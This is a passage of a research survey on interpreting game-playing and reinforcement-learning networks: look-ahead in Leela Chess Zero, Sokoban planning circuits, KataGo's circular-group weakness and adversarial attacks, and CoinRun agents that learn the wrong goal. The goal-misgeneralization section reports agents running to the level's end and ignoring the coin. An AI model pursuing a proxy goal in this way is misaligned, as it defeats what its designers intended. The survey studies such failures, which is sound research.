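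Du and colleagues asked how the network computes the activations in channel 118. They found 154 important channels across the first four layers. Running only the connections among these channels on the board with a breaker had an effect of 31.5%, about 40% of the effect of patching channel 118 directly. This would lower the ladder move's probability only to about 18%. The researchers therefore found where Leela Zero stores its evaluation of the breaker, but only part of how it computes that evaluation, and they left most of the 35 later layers unexplained.

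They also read the weights of the output layer and found that the network's score for passing depends mainly on activations along the top edge of the board, where stones seldom matter. Activations in the third row from the bottom also raised the score a little, so they predicted that the network would be more likely to pass when the best moves all lay in that row. Du built such a position and three rotated copies, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. The network's probabilities for the other moves were essentially the same on all four boards, but the probability of passing was two to three times as high on the original as on the rotated copies. The position was artificial, but a researcher studying only the network's inputs and outputs would have had little reason to try it.

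### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Unlike ladders in Go, most good chess moves don't follow a rule that a researcher could use to decide what to vary. Erik Jenner, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues therefore used a second, weaker version of Leela Chess Zero to choose the test positions for *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. They discarded the puzzles that the weaker network could solve, since those probably need no look-ahead, and from the rest kept the ones that the full network solved. This left 22,500, or 2.5%. In their running example, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

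Patching requires a second version of each position, with a difference that can be detected by looking ahead but not by simple rules of thumb. The researchers generated many small random changes, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected the full network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's output. Recognizing the effect of these changes should therefore require an ability that the weaker network lacks.

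Because each square is a token, the researchers could patch one square in one layer at a time. They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, where the log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn 50% into 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%. In the example, the network's choice of a knight move to g6 therefore depends heavily on activations for h4, a square the knight does not touch.

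The effect then moves to the landing square of the first move. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, seems to be responsible for much of this shift. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the single weight that links the landing squares of the first and third moves lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

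Jenner and colleagues also looked for signs that the network works out what a future move would achieve. They identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. For example, if the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed, except to the square it came from. In 60% of the puzzles tested, blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking at a random square, had little effect.

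Finally, they trained a probe to predict which of the 64 squares the third move lands on, given the network's activations and the first move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe saw only puzzles that the network had solved and that have a single best line, so 92% is not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary positions.

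The selection of puzzles also limits the other results. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. Jenner and colleagues do not describe the algorithm the network uses. They tested only one line of play at a time, so they do not claim that the network compares several.

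### Up to the seventh move

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the experiments to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. It sorts the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a "112" puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4.

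Sorting the puzzles this way showed large differences between types that the averages had hidden. L12H12 was the most important head for puzzles of type 112 but mattered less for other types, and no single head mattered much when all three moves landed on different squares. L12H12 was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in lines that do not.

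The fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. The effect was strongest in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent twice replies on the square the player has just moved to, and almost absent in 11233 puzzles. Cruz found similar patterns for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each distance. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move, the player's own fourth, it was low but above that of a random network. Seven moves is therefore the furthest lookahead Cruz could detect, in a set of 2,200 selected puzzles. When the opponent's moves landed on squares that no other move used, they had no significant direct effect under patching, although probes could partly decode them.

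Cruz also collected 609 positions in which the network split its probability about evenly between two first moves. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is some evidence that the network weighs alternatives, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

Even so, Cruz writes that he cannot tell whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned "sacrifice on g6, then rook to h4" as one pattern, in which case h4 would matter without any step-by-step calculation. The piece-movement heads are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because the network seems to use the squares the rook could reach from h4. They do not rule out that it flexibly combines many such patterns.

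### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tested whether look-ahead determines the same network's moves. If it did, a researcher who found look-ahead working in a position could predict that the network would play the right move. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to the network's architecture to get move probabilities after every layer, then held a tournament between layers. The middle layers played weakly, with an Elo rating that stayed near 1,000 from layer 5 to layer 10, while the full network reached 2,268.

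In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and collected 8,648 using the same kind of filtering as Jenner and colleagues. In 87.3% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network instead played a quiet move, one that doesn't force the opponent's reply. About 46% of the puzzles end in checkmate.

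A middle layer might find the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and L12H12 again carried information from it. A probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one position, zeroing a single attention weight in L12H12 lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network therefore seems to have looked ahead and then discounted the result.

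Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. For every legal move, they calculated how it would change Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. They then averaged these changes for each layer, weighting each move by the probability that layer gave it. Earlier layers favoured moves that create threats, while later layers gave more weight to the player's own safety.

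They then steered the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations. The best setting, which reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering in random directions did much worse.

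This supports the idea that caution contributes to the errors, but the steered network did more than recover forgotten solutions. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had preferred the right move. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so pushing a network towards aggression should improve its results even when it had not already found the answer. The evidence is stronger that a look-ahead mechanism can be present and active while the network plays a different move. This limits what researchers can learn about behaviour from a circuit, which may explain how the network finds a move but not what happens to that move afterwards.

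### Transcoders and sparse attention in chess

All of these studies began with a hypothesis about where to look. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't need one. They studied BT4, a newer Leela Chess Zero network, and trained transcoders to stand in for its feed-forward layers. For attention they used low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), another method developed on language models. Lorsa splits a layer's attention into many small units, each of which copies a single number between squares, and only a few are active on any square.

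Lin and colleagues interpreted 21 of the resulting features and wrote a rule for each, such as "this square holds an enemy knight". They used the rules to measure each feature's precision and recall on up to 1,000 activations.

| Feature | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight on this square | Transcoder | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn can capture a piece here | Transcoder | 97.0% | 86.6% |
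| Own knight can reach this square | Lorsa | 100% | 61.3% |
| Enemy rook covers this square along a rank | Lorsa | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Own queen or rook can give checkmate here | Transcoder | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Enemy queen threatens checkmate here | Transcoder | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The features for simple facts match their rules closely, and those for tactics match less well. Low recall probably means that a feature responds to a narrower situation than the rule describes, a problem Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose which features to check, and feature numbers run above 16,000 in a single layer, so the table is weak evidence of how interpretable a typical feature is.

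The human ratings are more informative on that point. Three chess players, two rated above 2,000 and one above 1,000, scored how consistent each feature's activations looked, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. The players also scored both kinds of feature as more complex than the neurons (2.25 and 2.54, compared with 1.45), though still fairly simple.

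To explain a particular move, Lin and colleagues build what they call a reasoning pathway:

1. They run the network on the position and list the active features.
2. They subtract each feature's contribution in turn and record how the probability of the move changes.
3. They keep the features with the largest effects.
4. They subtract each of these again and measure how much the later ones change.
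5. They draw the features as a graph, with the measured effects as connections, and remove the weak ones.

The main case is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

The pathway for the checkmate contains three Lorsa features that carry information from the bishop on d3 to h7. Blocking that connection lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.75% to 23.35%. Steering against the same features at twice the usual strength lowered it to 0.7%, although such a large change may itself have disrupted the network. Another feature marks squares that the black rook on f7 defends. It was correctly active on g7 but not on h7, because a knight on g7 blocks the rook. Copying its activation to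 h7, as if the rook defended that square too, lowered the probability of the checkmate to 9.32%. These interventions changed the probability in the direction a chess player would expect.

The researchers also wanted to know why the network undervalues the checkmate, and traced this to a white pawn on g2.

| Move | Original position | Pawn on g2 removed | Feature for the g2 pawn removed |
|---|---|---|---|
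| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

According to Lin and colleagues, the pawn makes the position seem secure, so the network gives too little weight to an immediate win. Removing the pawn feature causes a 37% drop in a feature linked to exchanging queens, which they take as a sign that the queen on h3 now looks unprotected. The removal also shifts the apparent threat by Black's rook or queen from g2 to g7.

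The table is good evidence that the g2 pawn matters, but the evidence for the rest of the explanation is much weaker. Steering against the queen-exchange feature raised the checkmate's probability by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn feature. It also raised the probability of the queen capture on d7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn feature nearly eliminated that move. Copying the threat to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by about 3 points. Each of these steps may be part of the mechanism, but together they leave most of the change unexplained. A pawn that protects the queen affects many things in a position, and the network may respond to several of them.

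Using other methods on an older network, Sandmann and colleagues also found that a preference for safety can hide a winning move. The two studies broadly support each other, but neither shows how its network computes that preference.

Lin and colleagues did measure, over many positions, how much the pathways for the network's top two moves overlap. They took the 100 most influential features in each pathway and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 7.05%, or roughly 13 shared features out of each move's 100. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was only 1.63%, or about three features. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. They conclude that the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel. But measuring overlap does not test whether the written account of any pathway is correct, and those accounts rest on one detailed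 case and a handful of further examples. Lin and colleagues also report that language models are still unreliable at interpreting the features, so extending the method to many positions would need a lot of work from strong chess players.

### The same network at different skill levels

In September 2026, Litman tested whether a mechanism traced under one setting works the same way under others (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*). The study used Maia-3, a transformer that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes the Elo rating of the player to imitate as an input, so Litman could change the network's skill without changing its weights.

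The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each. For every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, Litman ablated each head in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He summarised the results as a "causal center of mass", the average layer number weighted by the size of these changes. For example, suppose a head in layer 2 has an effect of 2 and a head in layer 5 has an effect of 1. The centre is (2×2 + 5×1) ÷ 3 = 3. If the layer 5 head's effect grows to 4, the centre moves to (2×2 + 5×4) ÷ 6 = 4, even though the layer 2 head's effect has not changed.

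Litman began with forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, here the king and queen. From the lowest rating to the highest, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at every one of the 18 steps for all four pieces. This seems similar to what happens in the invented example. A head in layer 2 contributed a roughly constant amount, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times more important for knight forks and accounted for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2500.

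Stronger players find forks more often, so Litman tested whether the centre shifts deeper at higher ratings because the network is more confident in the fork. The centre also shifted deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, for moves that became less likely as the rating rose, including blunders. A logit-lens measurement, which involves no ablation, also showed the fork's score approaching its final value in later layers at higher ratings.

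Litman compares the result with research showing that stronger human players plan further ahead, but his data give little support for the comparison. Checkmate puzzles shifted by similar amounts whether they took one, two or three moves. More than half of the shift for knight forks occurred between ratings of 700 and 1100, the level of weak club players. The study does show that a circuit traced at one rating would give too little weight to heads that matter at another. The main results come from one network of 23 million parameters, though Litman reports that initial tests on a smaller and a larger version agree.

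### The circular-group weakness

None of these methods has explained a well-known mistake that strong Go networks make. An opponent trained to exploit KataGo can lure it into building a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring. A human player could easily save the group, but KataGo does not defend it until too late. In one game analysed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo could still have rescued its stones and won by a huge margin until move 189. The attacking program won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that publishes the games.

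Attempts to train the weakness away have not removed it. KataGo's developers added positions from such attacks to its training games, and the researchers then trained new attackers against the updated network. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one new attacker won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The usual convolutional architecture doesn't seem to be the cause, because the attack also beats a Go program built on a transformer. An attacker trained only against KataGo also used this trick to win 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero playing at superhuman strength.

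David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed that the network has learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a tree but fails when the stones form a loop. A comment on *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* explains how this could happen. At each stone, the network may add up the liberty counts from neighbouring stones and pass on the total. This would count each liberty once in a branching group, where every path ends, but in a ring the total can travel back to where it began, and the network counts the same liberties again. To avoid this, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted. Rings are rare in Go, so training does little to encourage that. The commenter holds this view "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

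The error may concern eyes instead. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. One Go expert who commented on Du's study recommended investigating eyes. If a network counts part of an eye several times around a ring, it will evaluate the group as having two eyes and therefore safe. Miscounting liberties would have less predictable effects, because the number of liberties a group needs depends on the stones around it.

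The evidence for either account comes from the networks' play. KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large loop and fails when there is one, which strongly suggests that the loop matters but does not show which internal quantity is wrong. Patching could help, as it did for ladders. A researcher could build pairs of positions that differ only in whether the loop is closed, find the activations that differ, and test whether replacing them makes the network's evaluation reflect the danger. The researcher would have to choose the pairs carefully, because *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggests that KataGo's network also misjudges some loops with one stone missing.

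Du and colleagues noted in 2023 that understanding how Leela Zero counts liberties might explain the attack, and two participants in a Redwood Research programme began work on a related task. The researchers who developed the attack also said they planned to look for the mechanism inside the network. Researchers have partly traced how these networks read ladders, but they have not yet tested the miscounting hypothesis on the networks' activations.

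## Planning and goals in Sokoban and video-game agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has no human text or games to imitate, so researchers can't guess its methods from its training data. The reward doesn't determine which goal the agent learns either, because several goals can earn the same reward during training but lead to different behaviour later. To show that an agent plans, researchers have to find the plan inside the network and show that changing it changes the agent's later actions. Nanda hoped for this kind of evidence when he recommended studying such agents.

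Much of the research uses Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which an agent that simply goes for the nearest target will often make the level unsolvable.

### Signs of planning in behaviour

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained model-free agents, which have no built-in search and no explicit model of how the environment responds to an action. AlphaZero, by contrast, uses the rules of the game to search.

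Their most successful design was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids over the board like those in Leela Zero.

Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by its effects on behaviour. They looked for three:

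- **Generalisation.** After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had not seen, compared with 96% for the next-best network. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.
- **Learning from little data.** When the DRC trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version.
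- **Use of extra time.** Making the DRC wait for a few steps at the start improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without grids did not improve.

A planner should show all of these effects, but so might a network with many good rules of thumb. For example, waiting might help such a network because information about distant parts of the board has more time to spread through it.

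### Reading and changing the agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

Each square of the board was labelled with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if the agent would not do so again. The agent's own steps were labelled in a similar way. The labels come from the rest of the game, so a probe that predicts them from current activations is predicting the agent's future moves.

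Each linear probe received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. These probes did far better than probes that received the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores what it will do at a square in the activations for that square.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets during the first few moves. In one level, the network first routed a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few rounds of computation later, a longer route had replaced that one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. They picked these examples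 from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so the examples are weaker evidence than the averages over 1,000 games. When they made the agent wait for five steps in those games, the probes' predictions of its later moves kept improving.

To test whether the agent acts on the plan, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the activations for the appropriate square. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

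| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions also diverted the agent in about 30% of cases, so disturbance alone explains some of the successes. Their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route, while the trained probes worked consistently. The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

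In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues objected that these handcrafted levels were too easy. They ran similar tests on about 24,000 cases from a standard set of hard levels. They also edited the activations more precisely, raising the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set value and resetting its scores for the other directions to zero.

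Their probe for box moves predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Using it to edit the activations changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Edits with the probe for the agent's own steps succeeded much less often, at 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan. They suggest that the activations for other squares still contained the original plan, so a failed edit is not good evidence that the network ignores the plan.

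The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, even though every step reduces its reward. At the start of these walks, the probe's predictions had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar points in other games, and they improved faster than usual during the walks. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it often did so instead of walking. Training had apparently rewarded the delay because it gives the agent more time to compute before a push it cannot undo.

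### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies the same network's weights to find out how it produces the plan that the probes detect.

A manual inspection of all 96 channels found that 59 store paths. For example, if the agent is going to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "box down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "box right" channel on the next two. A researcher can therefore read the plan without a probe.

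The channels are connected by convolution kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. A 3×3 kernel computes a square's new activation from the old ones of that square and its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues describe how these kernels build a plan:

1. **Starting a path.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
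2. **Extending it.** In a "box right" channel, one kernel copies activation a square to the right, which extends a path forward from a box. Another copies it a square to the left, which extends a path backward from a target.
3. **Turning.** Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.
4. **Stopping.** Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values that keep the path from running into or past them.
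5. **Backtracking.** If a path hits a wall, the extension kernels also spread the negative values back along it. The path fades, and a different route can grow from an earlier junction.
6. **Choosing.** Where two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other's activation until only the stronger remains.
7. **Acting.** The box's path passes to channels for the agent's steps, and other channels then pick out the next move.

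Some of the network's channels store moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others store moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network can therefore store both plans when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. After the agent makes the earlier push, the later one moves into the short-term channel.

The researchers tested this account with several interventions, first erasing the information that groups of channels carried over from earlier moves while still letting the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels could explain only part of the difference.

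To test backtracking, researchers took a level in which a path runs into a wall and changed the activation at the wall from negative to positive. The network then drew its plan straight through the wall. They repeated this on cases from 512 levels in which a path had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The change kept the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as choosing between directions. To test how the network chooses between routes, they zeroed the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

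They also compared editing the path channels with editing activations through the earlier probes, again counting a success if any alternative direction worked.

| What the edit targets | Path channels | Earlier probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box moves | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent's steps | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's steps support this conclusion. For box moves, the difference is small and the reported margins of error (2.1 and 2.5 points) overlap, so the probes had already found most of the causal representation.

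It is less clear whether the network searches. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best, and could not find any value that the network assigns to each plan. The 2025 study describes the network backtracking and choosing between competing paths, and calls it a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own optimisation process. This mechanism meets much of the 2024 definition. But a path's strength depends largely on how quickly it connects a box to a target, not on predicted reward, so the network evaluates plans only in a loose sense.

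Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and found competition between directions in most of them. They located the channels with an automatic method that agreed only partly with their labels for the first network (F1 score of 73.7%). They could not label 21 of the first network's 96 channels, and they cannot explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

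### Repairing a failure on larger levels

The DRC's recurrent layers apply the same kernels at every square, so they can run on boards of any size, but its output layers cannot. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layers with a small probe that reads the next move, and tested the network on long zigzag corridors. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved zigzags up to 15×15. It failed on larger ones however long it waited.

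The explanation later came from the path channels, whose activations weaken as a path gets longer. On a 10×10 board, the kernels never had to sustain a very long path, but on a 40×40 board, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2. Without further training, the edited network solved zigzags up to 25×25 and a 40×40 level with a dead end, both of which the original had failed.

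This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to choose which weights to change and in which direction. But the explanation was not precise enough to identify the best edit in advance. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels, which seems the most natural repair, worked less well. The size of the change also matters. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but the appendix shows the network getting stuck in a loop on such a level at 1.4, so 1.2 is more reliable.

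### Features in CoinRun

CoinRun is a side-scrolling video game in which the agent dodges enemies and traps to reach a coin. A program generates its levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many different ones as they like. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used attribution to study an agent trained on CoinRun. Attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the network's output.

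The researchers used what they had learned to edit the network so that it should no longer respond properly to particular hazards, then checked which hazards made the edited agents fail. This is a stricter test than looking at pictures of features, because an edit based on a wrong interpretation would probably cause the wrong kind of failure. The test does not show that the researchers had found everything the agent responds to.

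Hilton and colleagues noticed that their results depended on using program-generated levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that reinforcement-learning networks become more interpretable as their training environments become more varied. One plausible reason is that an agent trained on a few levels can memorise what to do at each point, perhaps from details of the background. An agent trained on many levels does better if it learns to recognise an enemy wherever one appears.

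The evidence for the hypothesis is a measured relationship between interpretability and generalisation, meaning how well an agent does on new levels. Some other factor could improve both, so the relationship does not prove that variety produces interpretable features. If the hypothesis holds, it affects how far results from simple environments carry over, because an agent trained in a very uniform environment might be harder to interpret than one trained in a richer environment, even though its task is easier.

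### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The coin in CoinRun is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that tries to get the coin and one that tries to reach the end earn the same reward. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. They still dodged enemies and crossed the level, so the researchers distinguish this pursuit of the wrong goal from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

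More varied training reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that placing the coin at random within the last 20% of the level during training was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere in the level.

Success rates alone can hide the error, because an agent running right will bump into many coins on the way. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

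In these experiments, researchers exposed the wrong goal by moving the coin, not by looking inside the network. Hilton and colleagues had published their internal analysis of a CoinRun agent the year before. Finding a feature that detects coins would not have shown which goal the agent had learned, because an agent can detect the coin and still run to the end of the level. A researcher would have to test whether the coin or the end of the level controls the agent's movement, and would think of that test only if they already suspected the problem.

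Internal analysis has predicted a much milder error in Sokoban. The agent loses reward with each step, so it should prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from the network's mechanism that it would instead choose whichever route connected to the target first, whatever its length. They tested this in a level with two routes to the target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and preset the network's memory with a partial plan for each. When both plans were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer plan was three squares short and the shorter plan two, it chose the shorter route.

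Researchers used the network's weights to predict what it optimises and then confirmed the prediction, but they had to set up an artificial internal state to do so. In normal play the shorter route usually connects first, so the difference is mostly harmless. Researchers observed the zigzag failure in 2024, a year before they explained it. Together, the studies show that internal analysis can explain known errors and predict a small one, but they don't show that it would have caught an error as serious as ignoring the coin.

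### An agent that has to infer a hidden rule

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether SAEs can find what an agent has inferred from feedback. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sees a board of nine objects and puts them one at a time into four buckets. A hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. The researchers used two rules that depend only on an object's shape, and no shape goes into the same bucket under both. Circles, for example, go into bucket 0 under the first rule and bucket 1 under the second.

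The agent was a six-layer transformer that received the board and the results of up to eight earlier moves. It first learned to imitate a program's moves, then trained on reward. Its parameters stayed fixed during the tests, so it could adapt to the rule only by using the record of earlier moves. In the games the researchers show, it tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects the move. This is the best possible strategy, but the researchers give only examples and do not measure how often the agent uses it.

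They trained an SAE on the activations from which the agent chooses its moves, then compared the SAE's features with two kinds of concept, which bucket the agent chose and the shape of the object it chose. A feature matched a concept if the concept was present in at least 80% of the cases where the feature was active. They then measured how much of each concept its matching features covered together.

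| Concept | Share of cases covered | Share of activations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape (average of 4) | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Chosen bucket (average of 4) | 100% | 51.3% |

Whenever the agent chose a bucket, at least one qualifying feature for that bucket was active. But when any of these features was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only about half the time. Each feature is fairly accurate alone, but different features are wrong in different cases, so the errors add up when there are many features.

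Some individual features have a clear meaning. One is most active when the agent opens a game by putting a circle into bucket 1. These moves succeed about half the time, as expected from guessing which rule applies. Another is most active when the agent successfully moves a square into bucket 2, which is correct only under the first rule.

These results are better evidence about the agent's actions than about its beliefs. The checklist concepts describe the agent's next move, and the SAE was trained partly to predict the agent's choice, so finding features for shapes and buckets is not very surprising. The scores do not test whether a feature represents the rule itself before the agent acts on it. The analysis also used activations saved from finished games, which cannot show whether the agent uses the features. Editing a feature for one rule and checking whether the agent switches to the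 other would be a stronger test.

### Small networks in simple worlds

The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than Leela Zero. Sokoban contains walls, floor, boxes, targets and the agent, and each object occupies one square. CoinRun has a few kinds of enemy and obstacle, and the hidden-rules task has two rules. A researcher can list nearly everything a plan in such a world could involve, which is much harder in an environment with many kinds of object and action.

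The DRC's design also makes its plans unusually easy to find. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, so the plan for a square is stored at or near that square's position in the grid. Evidence of planning in other networks is less complete. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no recurrence, and preliminary probing results from a simplified version of Pac-Man. Researchers have described the mechanism in detail only for DRC networks playing Sokoban, and Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

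## Tests of findings that no human had

A superhuman chess network may rely on ideas that nobody has named, so when an interpretability method finds one, researchers can't check it against known concepts. They can still test whether people who study the finding get better at the task, whether it holds in situations that weren't used to produce it, or whether a laboratory experiment confirms a prediction based on it.

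### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. McGrath and colleagues had earlier found many human concepts in AlphaZero by probing, but probing requires labels, and nobody can label an unknown concept. Schut and colleagues instead used AlphaZero's preferences as labels.

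They started from AlphaZero's games and picked positions where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line that AlphaZero chose with a line that it rated lower, and skipped pairs with similar ratings because the choice between those may be arbitrary. They then looked for a direction *v* in the activations that is more active along the chosen line:

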